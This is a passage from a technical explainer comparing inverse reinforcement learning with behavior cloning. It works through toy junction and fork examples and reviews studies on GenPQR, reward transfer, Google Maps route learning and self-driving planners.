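Learning the features reduces the risk of leaving out one that matters, but it makes it harder to tell which reward is right. The new 5-unit road at the junction illustrates this trade-off.

| What the reward can depend on | Rewards that fit the 8:2 split | Predicted share on the new road |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One | 93% |
| Length and roughness | Infinitely many | Anything |
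| Length and roughness, with no negative costs | Infinitely many | Between 0% and 44% |
| A separate number for each road | Infinitely many | Anything |

Without roughness as a feature, the prediction is precise but wrong. Adding roughness makes the right prediction possible but doesn't single it out. The designer's knowledge that people don't enjoy long or bumpy roads narrows the range of predictions. A neural network that sees a photograph of each road could assign every road its own reward, so it would need some similar restriction.

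*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to learn the full set of rewards that fit an unknown expert depends on the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of fit with a measure of how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under a given reward. Suppose an expert likes muffins slightly more than cake and hates soup. A reward that ranks cake just above muffins doesn't strictly fit the expert's choice of a muffin, but it is much better than one that ranks soup first, and the measure reflects this difference. It still allows a reward of zero everywhere, because no behavior can fall short under that reward.

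Learned features therefore only partly remove the need for hand-chosen ones. Designers no longer have to write the exact terms of the reward, which saves substantial work. But the successful methods all restrict the reward in some other way, through a measure of similarity, a penalty, a small policy or a language model's prior knowledge, and a bad restriction can distort the learned reward as much as a bad feature can.

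Non-parametric imitation also requires a similar choice, of a distance measure, but a designer can check that measure against the recorded actions. The demonstrations don't include rewards, so IRL has to infer similarity indirectly, through a model of how the expert plans. On the police highway, that inference could be wrong and still look reasonable until the traffic changed.

A similarity measure for rewards sometimes needs to distinguish fewer situations than one for actions. Two equally rough roads can be equally unpleasant, so a reward function can give them the same value. A program that copies actions still has to distinguish them if avoiding one means turning left and avoiding the other means turning right.

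## What a learned reward adds to a copied policy

The logarithm of a cloned policy is already a reward that explains the demonstrations. This follows from the softmax model of choice used in maximum entropy IRL, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. What a more elaborate IRL method adds depends mainly on what changes after training.

### The logarithm of a policy

Leaving out the time steps, the equations behind maximum entropy IRL are

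$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Take a cloned policy $\pi$, set $r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, and guess that $V$ is zero in every state. Then $Q(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, and

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\ln \pi(a \mid s)} = \ln \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \ln 1 = 0,$$

which confirms the guess. The policy that the model predicts is $e^{\ln \pi(a \mid s)}$, the cloned policy again.

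The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the log-policy reward fits the demonstrations whatever the dynamics are. However, every action must have some chance of being chosen, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. At the junction, the rewards are $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for the smooth route and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ for the rough one. They differ by 1.39, the same as the difference between the costs from IRL.

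A similar correspondence holds outside the softmax model. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin redefine the two problems so that an explicit formula turns each solution of one into a solution of the other.

### Reward shaping

The log-policy reward can look very different from what the expert wanted. Suppose travelers at a fork can go right to a café, or left to a second fork with one road to a beach and another to a car park. A visit is worth 2 at the beach, 1 at the café and 0 at the car park, and the roads are worth nothing. Without discounting, the softmax model predicts that 76% of travelers go left at the first fork, and that 88% of those go on to the beach.

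Taking logarithms gives rewards of −0.28 for going left, −1.41 for going right, −0.13 for the beach road and −2.13 for the car park road. The café visit gets 0, because a traveler who has arrived there has no choice left to make. The totals for whole trips are more informative:

| Trip | Total true reward | Total log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then the beach | 2 | −0.41 |
| Left, then the car park | 0 | −2.41 |
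| Right, to the café | 1 | −1.41 |

Every total is 2.41 lower than the true one, so the differences between trips are all correct.

This is an example of potential shaping, which replaces a reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$$

for some function $c$ of the state. Along a trip, each step subtracts the $c$ of the next state and the following step adds it back. Only the $c$ of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with $c(s) = -V(s)$, where $V$ is the soft value under the true reward. At the first fork, $V$ is 2.41. They also note that all rewards producing the same softmax policy under the same dynamics are shaped versions of each other.

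### What the free reward can do

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* draws the practical conclusion in a theorem. Let $r^*$ be the expert's reward and $V_r^{\pi}$ the value of a policy under a reward $r$. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, in every state,

$$V^{\pi_1}_{\ln \pi} - V^{\pi_2}_{\ln \pi} = V^{\pi_1}_{r^*} - V^{\pi_2}_{r^*},$$

as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. The log-policy reward therefore ranks all policies correctly, including ones nobody has tried. It also gives the size of each difference, if the designer knows how random the expert's choices are. Otherwise it gives only the order.

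A planner with the old dynamics can use this to improve on the expert. Suppose that going left led instead to a market with ten identical stalls, each worth 0, while the café was still worth 1. The softmax model gives the market a value of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ because it offers ten options, so 79% of travelers go there. A clone that always takes the most common action would also go left. The planner picks the café because its log-policy total is −1.54, compared with −2.54 for any stall.

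Whether that is an improvement depends on why the travelers vary. If they vary because they make mistakes, the café is better. In Rust's model, they vary because they have real preferences the analyst can't see, so ten stalls give a traveler more chances to find one that appeals that day.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the log-policy reward can also predict what happens when an option disappears. If the beach road closes, a cloned policy that merely drops that road still sends 76% of travelers left at the first fork. Planning with the log-policy reward gives a total of −2.41 for going left, where only the car park remains, and −1.41 for going right, so 27% of travelers are predicted to go left, the same as under the true reward.

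The log-policy reward fails when the same actions start leading to different places. Suppose roadworks swap the roads at the first fork, so that left leads to the café and right leads to the second fork. Under the true reward, 24% of travelers would now go left. The log-policy reward still predicts that 76% will, because it assigns the beach's appeal to the left-hand road.

### GenPQR: choosing one reward from the many that fit

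Predicting behavior after the swap requires the right $c$, and the demonstrations contain no information about it. The designer has to add some. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this with a normalization, a statement about the average reward in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Here $\mu$ is a reference policy and $g$ gives the average reward under it. In the simplest case, $\mu$ always takes one "anchor" action whose reward the designer knows, such as doing nothing for a reward of zero. The method, GenPQR (short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), then has four steps:

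1. Train a classifier on the expert's state-action pairs, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)$.
2. Start with $Q = 0$. For every recorded transition, calculate a target $y_i$. Take the log-probability $\hat u$ of the recorded action, subtract the value of $g$ in that state, and add $\gamma$ times the average of $Q$ in the next state over the actions that $\mu$ would take there.
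3. Fit a regression that predicts $y_i$ from $s_i$ and $a_i$. Use it as the new $Q$, and repeat from step 2 until the results settle.
4. Calculate the reward, $\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

The classifier needs only state-action pairs, but the regressions also need next states. The method never searches for a good policy, because $\mu$ is fixed in advance and the target averages over $\mu$'s actions. It therefore needs much less computation than methods that plan again after every change to the reward.

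In the beach example, suppose the designer knows that the left-hand road and the car park are worth 0 and the café is worth 1. With exact probabilities, GenPQR recovers every reward, including the 2 for the beach. If the designer wrongly assumes that the café is worth 0, GenPQR gives the road to the café a reward of 1. Both sets of rewards reproduce the recorded trips exactly, but after the swap the correct set predicts that 24% of travelers go left, while the wrong set predicts 4%.

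The normalization therefore matters if the dynamics or the discount will change, or if someone wants to interpret the reward as what the expert values. It does not affect how policies rank under the old dynamics. GenPQR selects one reward from the many that fit by making an explicit assumption, which readers can question. Other IRL methods also select one, but often do so implicitly, through the features or the form of a network.

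Sometimes data can supply the normalization. For example, a hospital might have records that show average outcomes under standard care but not the treatments. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of states and outcomes to the expert's data reduced GenPQR's mean squared error from 0.44 to 0.21.

The other simulations compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of the reward only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, the errors were 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, they were 0.60 and 0.70. The anchor action's reward was zero in these simulations, so they don't measure the error that a wrong assumption about it would cause. GenPQR also has trouble with experts who almost always choose the same action, because small errors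 in tiny probabilities become large errors in their logarithms.

### Two ways to fit a reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closer connection between IRL and cloning. They compare two ways of fitting a reward in the softmax model. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward whose policy makes the recorded actions most probable. Min-max IRL chooses the reward under which the best policy outscores the expert by the least:

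$$\min_r \max_\pi \;\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}_E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \beta H(\pi)\Big).$$

The average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_E$ is over the demonstrations, $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, and $\beta$ sets how random the expert is.

With unlimited demonstrations, the two methods choose the same rewards. With a limited number, their losses on a single trajectory differ by a correction term:

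$$\text{min-max loss} + \sum_t \Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t]\Big) = -\beta \sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The sum on the left also includes a term for the starting state. Each term measures luck, or how much better the next state was than the average after that action. If actions have deterministic results and every trip starts in the same place, these terms are all zero and the two methods agree on any sample.

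Suppose a road leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 4. Its average value is 2, so each traveler's luck is +2 or −2. If seven travelers in ten reach the better state, their average luck is +0.8. Min-max IRL compares totals along the trajectories, so the reward it learns partly reflects this luck rather than the travelers' preferences. Maximum likelihood uses only their choices. But when outcomes are random, maximum likelihood is generally not a convex problem, as min-max IRL is, so a search for the best reward can stop at a poor one. The weight update in maximum entropy IRL, which subtracts the learner's feature totals from the expert's, is the min-max update, so with random outcomes it only approximates maximum likelihood.

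Cloning is a special case of min-max IRL. If the designer allows only rewards of the form $\beta \ln p(a \mid s)$, for policies $p$ in some family, then $V$ is zero everywhere and the luck terms vanish. Min-max IRL is then the same problem as cloning over that family, even with random outcomes. As long as the environment stays the same, IRL can add only a different restriction on the possible answers in this setting.

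#### How much data each restriction saves

A well-chosen restriction on the reward can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error in the predicted distribution of trajectories falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL had error bounds proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With the new rate, a hundred times as much data reduces the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state and one of the allowed rewards explains the expert, the error is proportional to $d/n$. In that case, they also prove that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate.

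Foster and colleagues' analysis gives the same $d/n$ rate for cloning a softmax policy with $d$ adjustable weights. So neither approach is more efficient in general, and the one that can correctly describe the expert with fewer adjustable numbers needs less data. In the town with 100 intersections, a reward with two weights would need about 150 times fewer demonstrations than a policy with 300 adjustable numbers, ignoring constants. However, this calculation assumes that IRL already knows the 40,000 numbers in the dynamics. If neither the allowed rewards nor the allowed policies include a good description of the expert, some error remains however much data there is.

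### Cloning and IRL on random problems

The theory does not establish how often rewards are simpler than policies. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin ask whether a reward is worth estimating at all.

They begin with error bounds. Let $\epsilon_C$ be the cloned policy's error rate in the states the expert visits. For any reward of size at most $R_{\max}$, the cloned policy's value is below the expert's by at most

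$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C,$$

averaged over those states. The bound for SCIRL, which trains a classifier on feature expectations, has almost the same form but adds the error in those expectations and a factor that can be much larger than 1. Piot and colleagues conclude that, in theory, "estimating a reward only adds errors".

The bounds don't show that SCIRL's policies are worse than cloning's, because they concern different rewards. The cloning bound limits the loss under the expert's true reward, while SCIRL's concerns only the learned one. Only cloning therefore has a guarantee about the reward that matters, but that guarantee is weak here. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments and a 1% error rate, it allows a loss of $200R_{\max}$, the largest possible.

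The experiments are more useful. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states after each action. The learner received one expert trajectory of between 50 and 500 steps. They compared a cloned classifier with SCIRL and with relative entropy IRL, which reweights logged behavior and therefore also received 50 short random trajectories. They repeated the test with 100 data sets per problem and three kinds of reward:

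| True reward | Result under the original dynamics |
|---|---|
| Dense: a random number for every state-action pair | Cloning did better as the trajectories got longer |
| Sparse: zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | IRL improved, and cloning got somewhat worse, especially with little data |
| State-only: a random number for every state, whatever the action | IRL did better than cloning |

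Their explanation is that a dense reward makes the near future matter most. A wrong action loses little reward, because the next state offers a similar range of rewards, while IRL has to estimate hundreds of separate rewards. When rewards are sparse or depend only on the state, the expert's actions matter mainly for the states they lead to. One wrong action can then lose a lot of reward, and the reward function is also simpler to learn.

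#### After the dynamics changed

Next, they changed the dynamics of each problem in 50 ways. Every action kept the same possible next states but got new probabilities of reaching them. The cloned policy stayed the same, while the IRL programs computed new policies from their learned rewards.

Piot and colleagues also evaluated the original expert's exact policy, which shows how well a perfect copy of the old behavior would perform. With dense rewards, this policy remained close to optimal and cloning was still the better choice. With sparse rewards, both IRL methods outperformed the perfect copy given enough data, and with state-only rewards they needed less data to do so. More demonstrations from the old environment could not have helped cloning close that gap, which makes this the study's strongest result for learning a reward.

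The IRL programs had a large advantage, however. They learned their rewards from data, but Piot and colleagues then optimized those rewards using the exact dynamics, including the new dynamics after each change. This was a sensible way to compare rewards without adding the errors of an approximate planner, but the cloned policy had no information about the dynamics. The results therefore show how much a learned reward helps when combined with a perfect model, which a learner with unknown dynamics doesn't have.

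### When the planner has only data

Piot, Geist and Pietquin removed this advantage a year later in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014). They repeated the comparison on the simulated highway from the SCIRL tests, but this time the IRL programs had to turn their rewards into policies by offline reinforcement learning on recorded transitions.

With five expert trajectories and no other data, the offline planner failed to converge and both IRL methods did badly. Adding 100 random trajectories of ten steps each allowed the planner to find good policies, and SCIRL then did much better than cloning. So SCIRL had done badly because the data lacked evidence about other actions, and a modest amount of random driving was enough to supply that evidence.

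They also proposed a compromise called reward-regularized classification (RCAL). It gives each action a score $q(s,a)$ and trains the scores to put the expert's actions first, as a cloned classifier does, but adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big|\, q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma \max_{a} q(s'_j,a) \,\Big|.$$

The expression between the bars is the reward that the scores imply, as in the cascaded method, and the penalty pushes it toward zero. This assumes that most steps bring no reward of their own. The penalty also ties the scores in each state to those in the next, so the program learns something from the order of events. It doesn't depend on whether an action was good, so it can use transitions from any behavior.

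RCAL requires no planning, and it needs no hand-chosen features because it builds its scores by adding up small decision trees. On the highway with expert data alone, it did better than plain cloning. With the random trajectories, it did about as well as SCIRL, using 30 trees compared with SCIRL's 3,645 features. On a second set of random problems, with up to about 100,000 states, RCAL did slightly better than plain cloning with expert data alone and much better with the extra transitions. The IRL methods did worse than RCAL there in both cases.

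All these tests used sparse rewards, which suit RCAL's assumption. RCAL also produces a policy for the original dynamics, so it improves copying but doesn't help the policy adapt to new dynamics. Still, its results suggest that much of what IRL gains from logged transitions is available without learning a separate reward.

### Closing one road and opening another

Adapting to a new road shows what a reward can add and how much of that depends on the designer. Suppose the smooth route at the junction closes and a new route opens with length 4 and roughness 0. The rough route, with length 2 and roughness 1, stays open.

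The cloned policy has no probability for a route that isn't in the log. If the program treats the new route as a replacement for the old smooth one, the program predicts that 80% of travelers will take it. The log-policy reward is also undefined for the new route.

A reward built from length and roughness does give a prediction. The ten travelers determined that the cost of roughness exceeds the cost of length by $\ln 4$, or $c_R = c_L + 1.39$. The new route has a reward of $-4c_L$, and the rough route has a reward of $-2c_L - c_R = -3c_L - 1.39$. The new route is therefore better by $1.39 - c_L$, and the probability of taking it is

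$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln 4 - c_L)}} = \frac{4}{4 + e^{c_L}}.$$

| Cost per unit of length | Cost per unit of roughness | Old smooth route | New smooth route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 80% | 78% |
| 1 | 2.39 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 4.39 | 80% | 17% |

All four rewards fit the old data equally well. The first row gives the same answer as treating the new route like the old one, so the naive copy amounts to assuming that length doesn't matter. That is a poor assumption about most travelers, and a designer who knows roughly how much they dislike an extra mile could do much better by using the reward. Without that knowledge, the designer's choice of reward is also a guess.

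Even if the cost of length is known to be 1, a sample of ten travelers is so small that the prediction could be anywhere from roughly 20% to over 90%. A larger log from the same junction would narrow that range, but only observations under other conditions could distinguish between the rows of the table.

### When a learned reward transfers

Observing the expert under two sets of dynamics can determine a reward that one set leaves ambiguous, but the two must differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the expert wants to be in one of the states. The actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and only a tiny effect in the second. With perfect knowledge of the expert's policies, the two environments together would determine the reward up to a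 constant. Yet a reward with the opposite sign, which is higher in the wrong state, fits the expert's behavior in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, one action keeps the learner in the right state and the other takes it out. A learner trained there on the reversed reward leaves the right state, so it does badly under the expert's reward.

The same work measures the difference between two environments by an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that its demonstrations cannot detect, and the angle describes how far apart these two sets are, ignoring constants. If $\theta$ is the angle and both experts come within $\hat\epsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

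$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

Halving a small angle roughly quadruples this bound. In a test on a grid, one expert faced a north wind and another an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

With a single expert, the guarantee covers only environments close to the original one. Without a second environment, restricting the reward can help. For instance, a designer may know that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. At the first fork in the beach example, this would rule out giving the road to the café its own reward. This restriction may also explain why IRL in the 2013 study worked best under changed dynamics when the rewards were state-only.

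Villin and colleagues tested how much variety in the environments matters. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories in random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Some methods saw the expert in only one environment, while others could use a set of ten. In some sets, the ten environments all differed from each other about equally, while other sets mixed near-duplicates with unusual environments. They measured each method's worst loss over 1,000 environments that no method had seen.

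| Method | Environments with demonstrations | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment each time | Up to ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | Ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| RIME, which copies experts from several environments with one policy | Several | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Behavior cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
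| GAIL | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, cloning did better than IRL in both columns, even though IRL could plan again with the exact dynamics of each new environment. Differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict the 2013 results, in which rewards from one environment transferred well. The 2013 study averaged over changes that kept the same possible next states, and its clearest successes involved especially simple rewards. Villin and colleagues measured the worst case over a much wider range of environments.

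Varying the demonstration environments made a bigger difference than whether the method learned a reward or a policy. When the environments were equally different, demonstrations from several of them lowered the copied policy's loss to 4.9, close to IRL's. When the differences were uneven, only IRL with well-chosen environments clearly beat plain cloning. IRL also had access to the true dynamics throughout, and the problems were tiny.

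A second test used 100 small mazes with the same goals but different walls. The program often selected unsolvable mazes for demonstrations. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that no other cell was worth more than its neighbors. Old logs may contain similar cases by chance, such as a week when a popular road was closed.

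## Large problems with known or simulated dynamics: routing, driving and text

Villin and colleagues gave IRL the exact dynamics of every maze, which a learner rarely has. In a few large applications, though, the dynamics take little work to obtain. A digital map lists which roads meet at each intersection. Engineers can predict quite accurately how a car responds to steering and braking. When a program writes text, the next state is the current text plus one more word or part of a word. These applications are well suited to learning a reward because the dynamics model that IRL needs already exists.

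Comparisons with cloning are also harder to interpret because the program that learns a reward often has a simulator, a planner or safety rules that the cloned policy lacks, and any of these could explain a better result.

### Route recommendation in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues learned a reward for routes from 110 million recorded trips and tested it on another 10 million. The states are about 200 million road segments worldwide, and the actions are turns from one segment to the next. An average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments. The travelers were using Google Maps navigation, so its suggestions probably influenced many of the routes.

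Routes planned with the learned reward matched more trips than those from a hand-tuned baseline, which combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving, the share of test trips matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24.1%. The driving figures are worldwide, while the two-wheeler figures come from a smaller test in nine metropolitan areas.

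#### Planning carefully only at the start

At this scale, the main obstacle is the planning step that IRL repeats after each change to the reward. The study's algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), saves time by allowing for random choices only in the first $H$ steps of a predicted route:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method, to find the cheapest route from every segment to the destination. The reward of that route is the segment's starting value.
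2. Starting from these values, do the soft backward calculation from maximum entropy IRL $H$ times.
3. Predict routes by following the resulting random policy for $H$ steps and the cheapest route after that.
4. At each segment of a recorded trip, predict where the model would go from there, and where it would go after first making the traveler's actual turn. Raise the reward of roads that are more common in the second prediction, and lower the reward of those that are more common in the first.

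With no limit on $H$, this is maximum entropy IRL. With $H = 1$ it is a form of Bayesian IRL, and with $H = 0$ it is an older method that compares the recorded trip with a single best route. Setting $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing many options for the next few turns and only roughly estimating the rest.

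The full maximum entropy calculation can also fail on a road network, because it adds up the weights of all possible routes, including those with endless detours. If every segment leads to two others and has a reward of $-c$, each extra step doubles the number of routes and multiplies each route's weight by $e^{-c}$. The total is infinite if $c$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. RHIP avoids this because it considers alternatives for only a limited number of steps.

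Two further shortcuts made worldwide training possible. The program learned a separate reward for each region, and it merged segments that had only one exit. Merging them and splitting up the busiest intersections made training 2.7 times as fast. Training the final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single GPU.

#### Where the improvement came from

In the nine metropolitan areas, Barnes and colleagues combined four IRL algorithms with four kinds of reward. The table shows the percentage of car trips that each combination matched exactly. LEARCH compares each trip with a single best route. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3% of trips and the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7%.

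| Reward | LEARCH | Bayesian IRL | Maximum entropy IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| A separate parameter for each road link | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network plus separate parameters | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The choice of reward mattered much more than the choice among the three probabilistic algorithms. With RHIP, learning the weights on ordinary road features gained 2.8 points over the baseline. Replacing those features with a parameter for each link gained another 3.7, and adding a neural network gained 1.0. In the bottom row, the three probabilistic algorithms are within half a point of each other. RHIP's lead over the next-best algorithm was 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The p-values for these differences, 0.051 and 0.122, are above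 the usual threshold of 0.05, although Barnes and colleagues call the differences significant.

The per-link reward is far from the short, general description that Ng and Russell had in mind. It has 360 million parameters, some of which correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The program learned a large bonus for that segment, which canceled the private-property penalty. Such a correction helps with every trip past the gate, but not with any other road. Rewards trained in one region also worked less well in others.

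#### The argument from changing destinations

Barnes and colleagues did not train a cloned policy because the destination changes with every request, so the study does not compare IRL with cloning. The correct turn at an intersection depends on where the traveler is going, so a table of policies needs an entry for each combination of segment, turn and destination, while a reward needs one only for each segment and turn. In the earlier town with 100 intersections, policies for all 100 destinations would have 30,000 free numbers, compared with 400 for a reward that covers every move. To plan for a new destination, the program keeps the same reward and changes where the trip ends.

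Using the reward also takes less computation than using a policy. Google can calculate the reward once for every link in the network, store the results and answer each request with a fast graph search. A policy network would have to run at each of the 100 or so segments of a typical trip, for every request. With an up-to-date map, the planner can also route around a closed road without any retraining.

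This is a convincing reason for a mapping company to prefer a reward, but it does not show that a cloned policy would be less accurate. The count of table entries doesn't apply to a neural network that takes the destination as an input and applies what it learns about one destination to others. That network would be a natural comparison, as would a simpler program that looks up past trips between nearby points.

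The reward learner was also given the exact road graph and predicted travel times, and it started from the hand-tuned baseline. The designers required every reward to be zero or negative, which rules out solutions like the one in the junction example, where travelers seem to enjoy longer roads. The study is therefore strong evidence that IRL can work at a very large scale when the dynamics are supplied, but it doesn't show whether IRL works when the learner has to discover them.

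### Driving: a known car among unknown drivers

Driving is harder because only part of the dynamics is known. A bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, calculates the car's next position from the steering and acceleration. There is no such formula for other drivers, so simulators often replay their recorded movements. These are realistic as long as the learner stays close to the original trip. If the learner drives more slowly than the original driver did, a recorded car may run into it from behind.

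#### Waymo's comparison

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared four training methods on more than 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. Cloning used only the recordings. MGAIL, a relative of GAIL, also trained in the simulator. SAC used reinforcement learning with a hand-written safety reward. BC-SAC combined that reward with the cloning loss.

The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenarios. A failure is a collision or leaving the road at any point in a clip of about ten seconds. Progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver.

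| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| SAC, hand-written reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The study's main result is that BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL in the hardest scenarios, and 55% fewer than plain cloning. Across all scenarios, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and made more progress. The simulator also complicates the comparison, because 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that Lu and colleagues sorted by cause were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the learner after it had left the recorded trip.

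People wrote BC-SAC's reward, so its results are not evidence for IRL, although they are often cited as evidence against imitation. For learned rewards, the relevant comparison is between MGAIL and cloning, and MGAIL had fewer failures with every training set. But MGAIL also had a simulator and a model of the car, which cloning did not, and it could adjust its policy by calculating how each action would change the simulated result.

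Training the cloned policy only on difficult scenarios reduced failures more than switching to MGAIL did. When trained on all scenarios, the cloned policy failed in 9.7% of the hardest ones and MGAIL failed in 7.3%. The cloned policy trained only on difficult scenarios failed in 5.8%.

#### Choosing among candidate paths on real roads

The self-driving company Motional used a learned reward to drive a car on the Las Vegas Strip. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes the planner, DriveIRL. It avoids most of the planning problem by using hand-written rules to generate between 50 and 150 possible paths for the next few seconds, which a neural network then scores. Training turns the scores into probabilities, as at the two-route junction, and treats the path closest to what the human driver did as the correct answer.

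This is ordinary classification, so it is close to cloning. The main difference is that a cloned policy takes in the present scene and outputs an action, while DriveIRL compares paths using hand-chosen features of their predicted results, such as the time to a possible collision and the distance to the car ahead. Removing the time to collision raised the simulated collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%.

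On the road, DriveIRL drove 8.8 of 11 miles by itself. The safety driver took over twice because of unwanted behavior, and otherwise where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. With a hand-written filter that removed unsafe paths, DriveIRL drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles by itself, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to measure safety. In simulation, Phan-Minh and colleagues compared the planner with a standard car-following formula and with driving at constant speed, but not with a cloned policy.

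Motional's next planner, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), had a longer road test. It generates paths with a tree search instead of rules. The search tries sequences of speeding up and slowing down in a simple model of the car, and rates them with a hand-written cost for collisions, comfort and speed. The planner then uses a reward learned from 1,360 hours of human driving to pick the most human-like of the 100 best paths.

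| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward with rule-based paths (DriveIRL) | 64 | 1.4 |
| The same with a safety filter | 88 | 6.8 |
| Tree search without a learned reward | 116 | 7.7 |
| Tree search with a learned reward (TreeIRL) | 268 | 17.9 |

The learned reward was most useful when a hand-written cost had already removed the bad options. Adding it to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers. Each of those two planners had only about 15 takeovers, so the true ratio of their distances could be from roughly 1.1 to 4.7. The learned reward did much worse with the rule-based paths and no safety filter. These tests covered only staying in a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, which is a small part of driving.

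Tomov and colleagues tested a cloned planner, but only in simulation. It caused collisions in 5% of about 7,000 scenarios, compared with 1% for TreeIRL. Tree search without the learned reward also caused collisions in 1%, so the difference doesn't show that learning a reward helps. The search had a motion model and an explicit penalty for collisions, and the cloned planner had neither. The cloned planner may also have been a weak example of cloning, because its network was designed to predict how traffic will move.

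#### One network, four training methods

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training the same small network in four ways. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,500 hours of driving in four cities. It scores each planner from 0 to 100 while the other vehicles either replay their recordings or react according to simple rules. The last row of the table shows a larger cloned planner for comparison.

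| Training method | Others replay recordings | Others react |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL (learned reward) | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus a safety reward, as in BC-SAC | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Reward for staying near the expert (DriveMLP) | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Flow Planner, a larger cloned network | 90.4 | 83.3 |

Learning a reward with AIRL helped when other vehicles reacted, but it performed much worse than the best method. AIRL remained unstable even after Canevaro and colleagues added two standard remedies for adversarial training. On a simpler highway simulator, it did about as well as DriveMLP but needed three times as many training steps.

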